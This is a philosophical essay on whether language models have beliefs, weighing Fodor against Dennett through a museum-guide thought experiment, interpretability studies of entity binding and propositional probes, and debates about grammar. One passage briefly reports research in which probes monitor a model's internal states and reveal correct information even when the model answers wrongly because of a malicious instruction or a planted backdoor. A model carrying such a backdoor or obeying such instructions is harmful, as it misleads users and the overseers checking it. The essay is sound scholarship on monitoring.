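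Imagine two language models, Index and Mesh, that answer visitors' questions in a museum. Both give the museum's closing time as five. When a visitor arrives at a quarter to five, both answer that she has fifteen minutes and advise her not to start the hour-long tour. They have given the same answers to a million questions.

Index contains a separate state for each thing we would say it believes. If its engineers change the closing time in the relevant state from five to six, its advice about tours also changes, but the ticket price it gives stays the same. Mesh has no such states, and any internal change that makes it give a different closing time also disturbs its answers about tickets, dinosaurs and the café.

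A simple kind of memory shows how this difference could arise. Suppose a model files each answer vector aᵢ under a question vector qᵢ of length 1, and adds all the results together in one table:

M = Σ aᵢqᵢᵀ.

Multiplying the table by a question vector retrieves the answer, plus some interference from other facts. To change the answer to question i by an amount δ, the engineers add δqᵢᵀ to the table. This also changes the answer to question j by

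(qᵢ · qⱼ)δ.

If all the question vectors are at right angles, this quantity is zero and they can change each fact separately. But a table with 1,000 columns can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, so if it stores 10,000 facts, some question vectors must overlap. The more they overlap, the further each change spreads. The model can still answer correctly as long as the right answer stands out from the interference. Index and Mesh are the two ends of this scale, and a real model may well fall between them.

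Neither one is Block's machine, with its list of conversations. As Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, real language models are not such machines either, because they produce text that does not appear in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount of that data.

Dennett would say that both guides believe the museum closes at five, since their behavior shows the same pattern. Fodor would accept that Index believes it, provided its states also cause one another by virtue of their form. His verdict on Mesh depends on what happens while it answers. Fodor requires an inner token when a thought takes part in a mental process, but the system need not store that token permanently. So Mesh might qualify if it briefly formed a state meaning "closes at five" whenever the question came up. If it never did, Fodor would have to say that Mesh only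 behaves as though it had the belief.

Several tests could distinguish the two models.

| Test | What Index should do | What Mesh may do |
|---|---|---|
| Change the closing time from inside | Change everything that depends on it and little else | Change unrelated answers as well |
| Train it on the sentence "The museum now closes at six" | Also allow later tours | Repeat the sentence but keep the old tour times |
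| Set a random 1% of its numbers to zero | Lose a few facts completely | Get slightly worse at everything |
| Ask in an unfamiliar way, such as through a riddle | Keep to one closing time | Imply different closing times in different answers |

The riddles could show that the models differ without making Dennett and Fodor disagree. If Mesh's answers implied several closing times, Dennett, like Fodor, would have a reason to doubt that it believed any one of them. The two disagree only if Mesh passes every such test and the difference appears only when someone alters the inside of the models. Dennett would then say that both guides hold the same belief but work differently, while Fodor would say that only one of them holds it.

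Dennett's verdict is more useful to visitors, who only need to know what the guides will say. Fodor's distinction matters to the museum when its hours change, because it can correct a single state in Index but may have to retrain Mesh and check all its answers again. The state in Index also explains why its advice about tours agrees with its stated closing time, since both depend on that state. Training rewarded Mesh for consistent answers, which explains how it came to give them but not how it produces them now. Some mechanism must be responsible, and Fodor is right that a match would be a good explanation, but he would be wrong to assume that it is the only possible one.

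### Which country goes with Alice

Research on "binding" bears directly on a separate question, whether the states inside real models have parts like those of a sentence. Suppose we give a model the sentence "Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand." Features for Alice, Bob, France and Thailand aren't enough to determine where Bob lives, because all four would also be active if Alice and Bob changed places. The model also has to record which country goes with which person.

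Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models do this by adding labels. In simplified form, the activations are

Alice: n(Alice) + u₁, France: c(France) + v₁

Bob: n(Bob) + u₂, Thailand: c(Thailand) + v₂

where n(Alice) is the part that identifies Alice, c(France) is the part that identifies France, and u₁ and v₁ are the labels for the first pair. When someone asks about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his.

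They tested this mainly on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. In one experiment, they replaced the activations at "France" with those from another text that had a different country in the same place. The model then favoured the new country's capital for Alice and still favoured Bangkok for Bob. In another experiment, they made the model treat the two names, or the two countries, as if they had swapped positions. This hardly changed its answers, so the labels seem to move with the activations.

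The researchers also changed the labels alone. They subtracted the average activation for the first country, taken over many texts, from the average for the second. The individual countries cancel out, leaving v₂ − v₁. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the two labels and make the model place Alice in Bangkok. This reduced the model's accuracy on the original pairs from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the labels on the names had the same effect. But when they swapped both sets, so that Alice and France matched again, accuracy returned to at least 97%. If the changes had merely damaged the activations, making both should have lowered accuracy more than making one. Adding random vectors instead had almost no effect.

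These results support all three of Fodor's claims, but only for information in the text the model is reading. The activations are vehicles for that information. They act separately enough that researchers could change which country the model assigned to Alice without changing Bob's. Because any name can share a label with any country, a model that can represent one pairing can represent another with the same parts, which is how Fodor explained systematicity. The researchers found such labels in every large enough model of the two families they tested, and labels from one task also worked in others.

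However, no single state in the model means "Alice lives in the capital of France". The model has two activations with matching labels. I think Fodor could accept this, since the parts are there and the model responds to the relation between them. But names and countries are different kinds of thing, so these experiments do not show how a model would distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which models used a different mechanism. They say they use "believes" only for brevity and do not assume that models have beliefs in the human sense.

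Later work shows that models don't rely on labels alone. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), models use a pair's place in the order mainly when the pair comes near the beginning or end of the text. In the middle, this signal is less precise, and models also use two other mechanisms. A lexical mechanism uses the name itself to find its partner, and a reflexive mechanism points directly to the answer. The study found this mixture in nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, across ten tasks. The earlier tests with Alice and Bob were unlikely to reveal it because they used only two pairs, so neither was in the middle. This result still supports reusable parts, but it counts against the simplest version of the match, in which each fact has one vehicle and one way of taking effect.

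### From pairs to propositions

Researchers have also tried to read whole propositions from activations. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), an early attempt, used stories about beakers of coloured liquid. Each story begins with the contents of each beaker, followed by what someone pours or mixes. The researchers wrote a sentence for every possible final state of a beaker and turned the sentences into vectors. They trained a probe to pick the correct sentence using the activations at the words that first described that beaker. Such probes found information about the later state in those activations, which suggests that the model keeps something like a file on each object.

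Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt went further in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024). Some of their probes identify the people, jobs and other items in a text, and the method then joins these items into propositions by measuring how well their labels match. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", it recovers that Greg works as a nurse and Laura as a physicist. They developed the method on simple texts, but it also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

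When the model answered wrongly because of a malicious instruction, a planted backdoor or a gender stereotype, the propositions from the probes still tended to match the text. An interpreter who relied on the answers alone would have misjudged what information the model had. This result supports Fodor's claim that content has inner vehicles, and it brings researchers closer to Chalmers's thought log.

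It is weaker evidence that the vehicles are sentences. The researchers decided in advance which kinds of fact to look for, and their method combined the parts into a proposition. The model may also combine them when it produces an answer, but the grammar of the recovered sentence could come partly from the probe. A correct proposition about Greg also doesn't show that the model believes it, because the model may only be representing what the text says.

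*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a model contains a complete list of its current beliefs. The study used texts about seven boxes, each holding up to three objects, and instructions that changed their contents. Probes could not reliably recover the contents of all the boxes from the activations at the last word, even in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The scoring was, if anything, generous, because with 21 objects in seven full boxes, a probe that always predicted that an object was absent from a given box would be right 18 times out of 21.

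Better probes might still find what these missed, as happened in the Othello experiments. If they do not, the model probably stores pieces of the story at different words and combines them when someone asks about a box. Fodor could accept that, because he treats beliefs that we would infer but have not yet thought as dispositions. But then, as Dennett would expect, many of the beliefs we ascribe to the model between questions would have no tokens of their own.

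### Is grammar in the language or in the head?

Linguists and philosophers have recently had much the same argument about grammar. Language models usually continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", although "cabinet" is the nearer noun. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say that the grammatical subject is a real pattern in Dennett's sense because it briefly and usefully describes what both people and models do. The underlying processes may be messy and match the linguist's categories only roughly. They think a theory that described those processes without mentioning subjects would be like the Martians' physics of the stockbroker, accurate but missing something.

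Futrell and Mahowald also imagine finding a single neuron in a model that tracks c-command, a relation between parts of a sentence's tree structure. The neuron would be positive whenever the first of two words c-commanded the second, and negative otherwise. This would be strong evidence that the relation is useful for processing English and that a model can learn it without much built-in knowledge of language. If researchers found nothing of the kind, they might have used the wrong method, models might not need the relation, or people might not need it either. Futrell and Mahowald don't expect any real result to be so clean, and they don't think grammar needs such a result to count as real.

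In *The language of real patterns*, one of 25 commentaries on the article, Nefdt and Ladyman ask whether this pattern is in the sentences people produce or in the minds that produce them. They also suggest that the comparison with Dennett may be the wrong way round. In the Game of Life, complicated gliders and eaters emerge from simple, exact rules. If language is similar, the rules of formal grammar might be the underlying mechanism, and the patterns that language models pick up would emerge from it.

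Futrell and Mahowald reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that beliefs are a better comparison for grammar than gliders. On their view, beliefs are simple descriptions of something very complicated, and we believe things we have never thought about, for example that the moon is not made of cheese. They think grammar is probably similar. Their reply shows that a pattern can be simple even if its basis is not. But the moon example is a tacit belief, and Fodor had already set tacit beliefs aside. The example does not show that beliefs we are actively using lack matching inner states, or settle whether speakers use the rules of grammar when they talk.

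Experiments on models can answer a version of Nefdt and Ladyman's question. Millière and Buckner describe a study in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model became worse at making verbs agree. In another, models trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb still got agreement right when many words came between them. So at least part of the pattern is in the model as well as in its sentences. The match with grammar is imperfect, though. Futrell and Mahowald report that one model represented the subjects of passive verbs as less subject-like than those of active verbs with an object, whereas traditional grammar counts both equally as subjects.

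In his commentary *Keeping it real*, Millière thinks that calling grammar a real pattern understates what interpretability can find. Many regularities are real patterns, but a grammar also describes how a speaker builds and transforms structured representations step by step. For example, a model that makes the verb agree with the first noun and a model that finds the subject will both choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They will choose differently after "If the keys are missing, the owner", where the first noun is plural but the subject of the next verb is singular. Researchers can also examine a model's internal states with the kind of swap they used on the sentences about Juana and Kristi, copying the part that seems to represent whether the subject is singular or plural and checking whether the verb changes.

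Some maps would fit any algorithm to any network. To exclude them, Millière wants researchers to use simple maps and to require correct predictions for new interventions and unfamiliar sentences. Fodor's match needs nearly the same conditions. Millière still calls algorithms a special class of real patterns, so one can ask Fodor's question about mechanisms in Dennett's vocabulary. Futrell and Mahowald welcome the research, but in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* they doubt that it will identify one algorithm as the real one and expect the answer to be a matter of degree.

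A clear answer about models might still tell us little about people. Philip Resnik, another commentator, imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written, become brilliant conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains. He sees no reason to expect their brains to use the same mechanisms as ours. After all, sharks and dolphins both catch fish, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from studying sharks. That is true, but they might learn only that animals can find fish in different ways.

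Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, take a position between these. They think language models are good scientific models of some aspects of language because the models capture what is and is not possible in it. A model can do that without working the way a speaker's brain does. Sentence-like structure in a language model would therefore show that Fodor's mechanism can produce fluent language, but it would not establish his claim that human beings use that mechanism.

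### If features are tools as well

An instrumentalist can avoid all three arguments by treating features as she treats beliefs. In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke applies the positions of Fodor, Dennett, Rorty and Churchland to the concepts that researchers find in models. Goedecke concludes that a pattern of activations exists only insofar as it is a useful tool for prediction, though a footnote includes a weaker version for realists, in which usefulness is our evidence that a pattern tracks something real.

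Goedecke illustrates the danger of overly flexible probes with a mind-reader who knows German and examines someone who does not. The mind-reader could combine the brain's responses to individual letters into a pattern that appears whenever the person sees a German verb. The person still wouldn't know what a German verb was, and that knowledge would be in the mind-reader's method.

If instrumentalism about features is right, researchers can switch between dictionaries of features without asking which is correct. But features would then not be evidence for Fodor's view, since a mere tool for describing a model cannot be one of the causes inside it.

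But the German example is hard to state in instrumentalist terms. It depends on a difference between what is in the brain and what the mind-reader adds, and the constructed pattern might be very good at predicting when the person is looking at a German verb. An instrumentalist could reply that the pattern would not help predict what the person says or does. That is a good reason to reject it, and Goedecke similarly advises readers not to trust a feature until researchers have made it stronger or weaker and seen the behaviour change. But this test is a problem for the instrumentalist. We can't change what a system does just by changing our description of it, so if strengthening a feature changes the output, something in the system must have changed.

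She could say that the numbers in the activation changed, and that only the division into features is a tool. This is consistent, but those numbers are themselves patterns in the voltages of computer chips. If she counts every higher-level description as a useful fiction, Wallace's argument about fluids and molecules implies that she has to count the numbers as fictions too.

She could instead be a realist about features and an instrumentalist about beliefs, but she would need a reason to treat the two differently. Fodor has one, because he thinks that only inner states can play the causal role of beliefs. An instrumentalist who adopts that reason accepts his standard for what counts as a belief, and differs from him only in thinking that nothing meets it.
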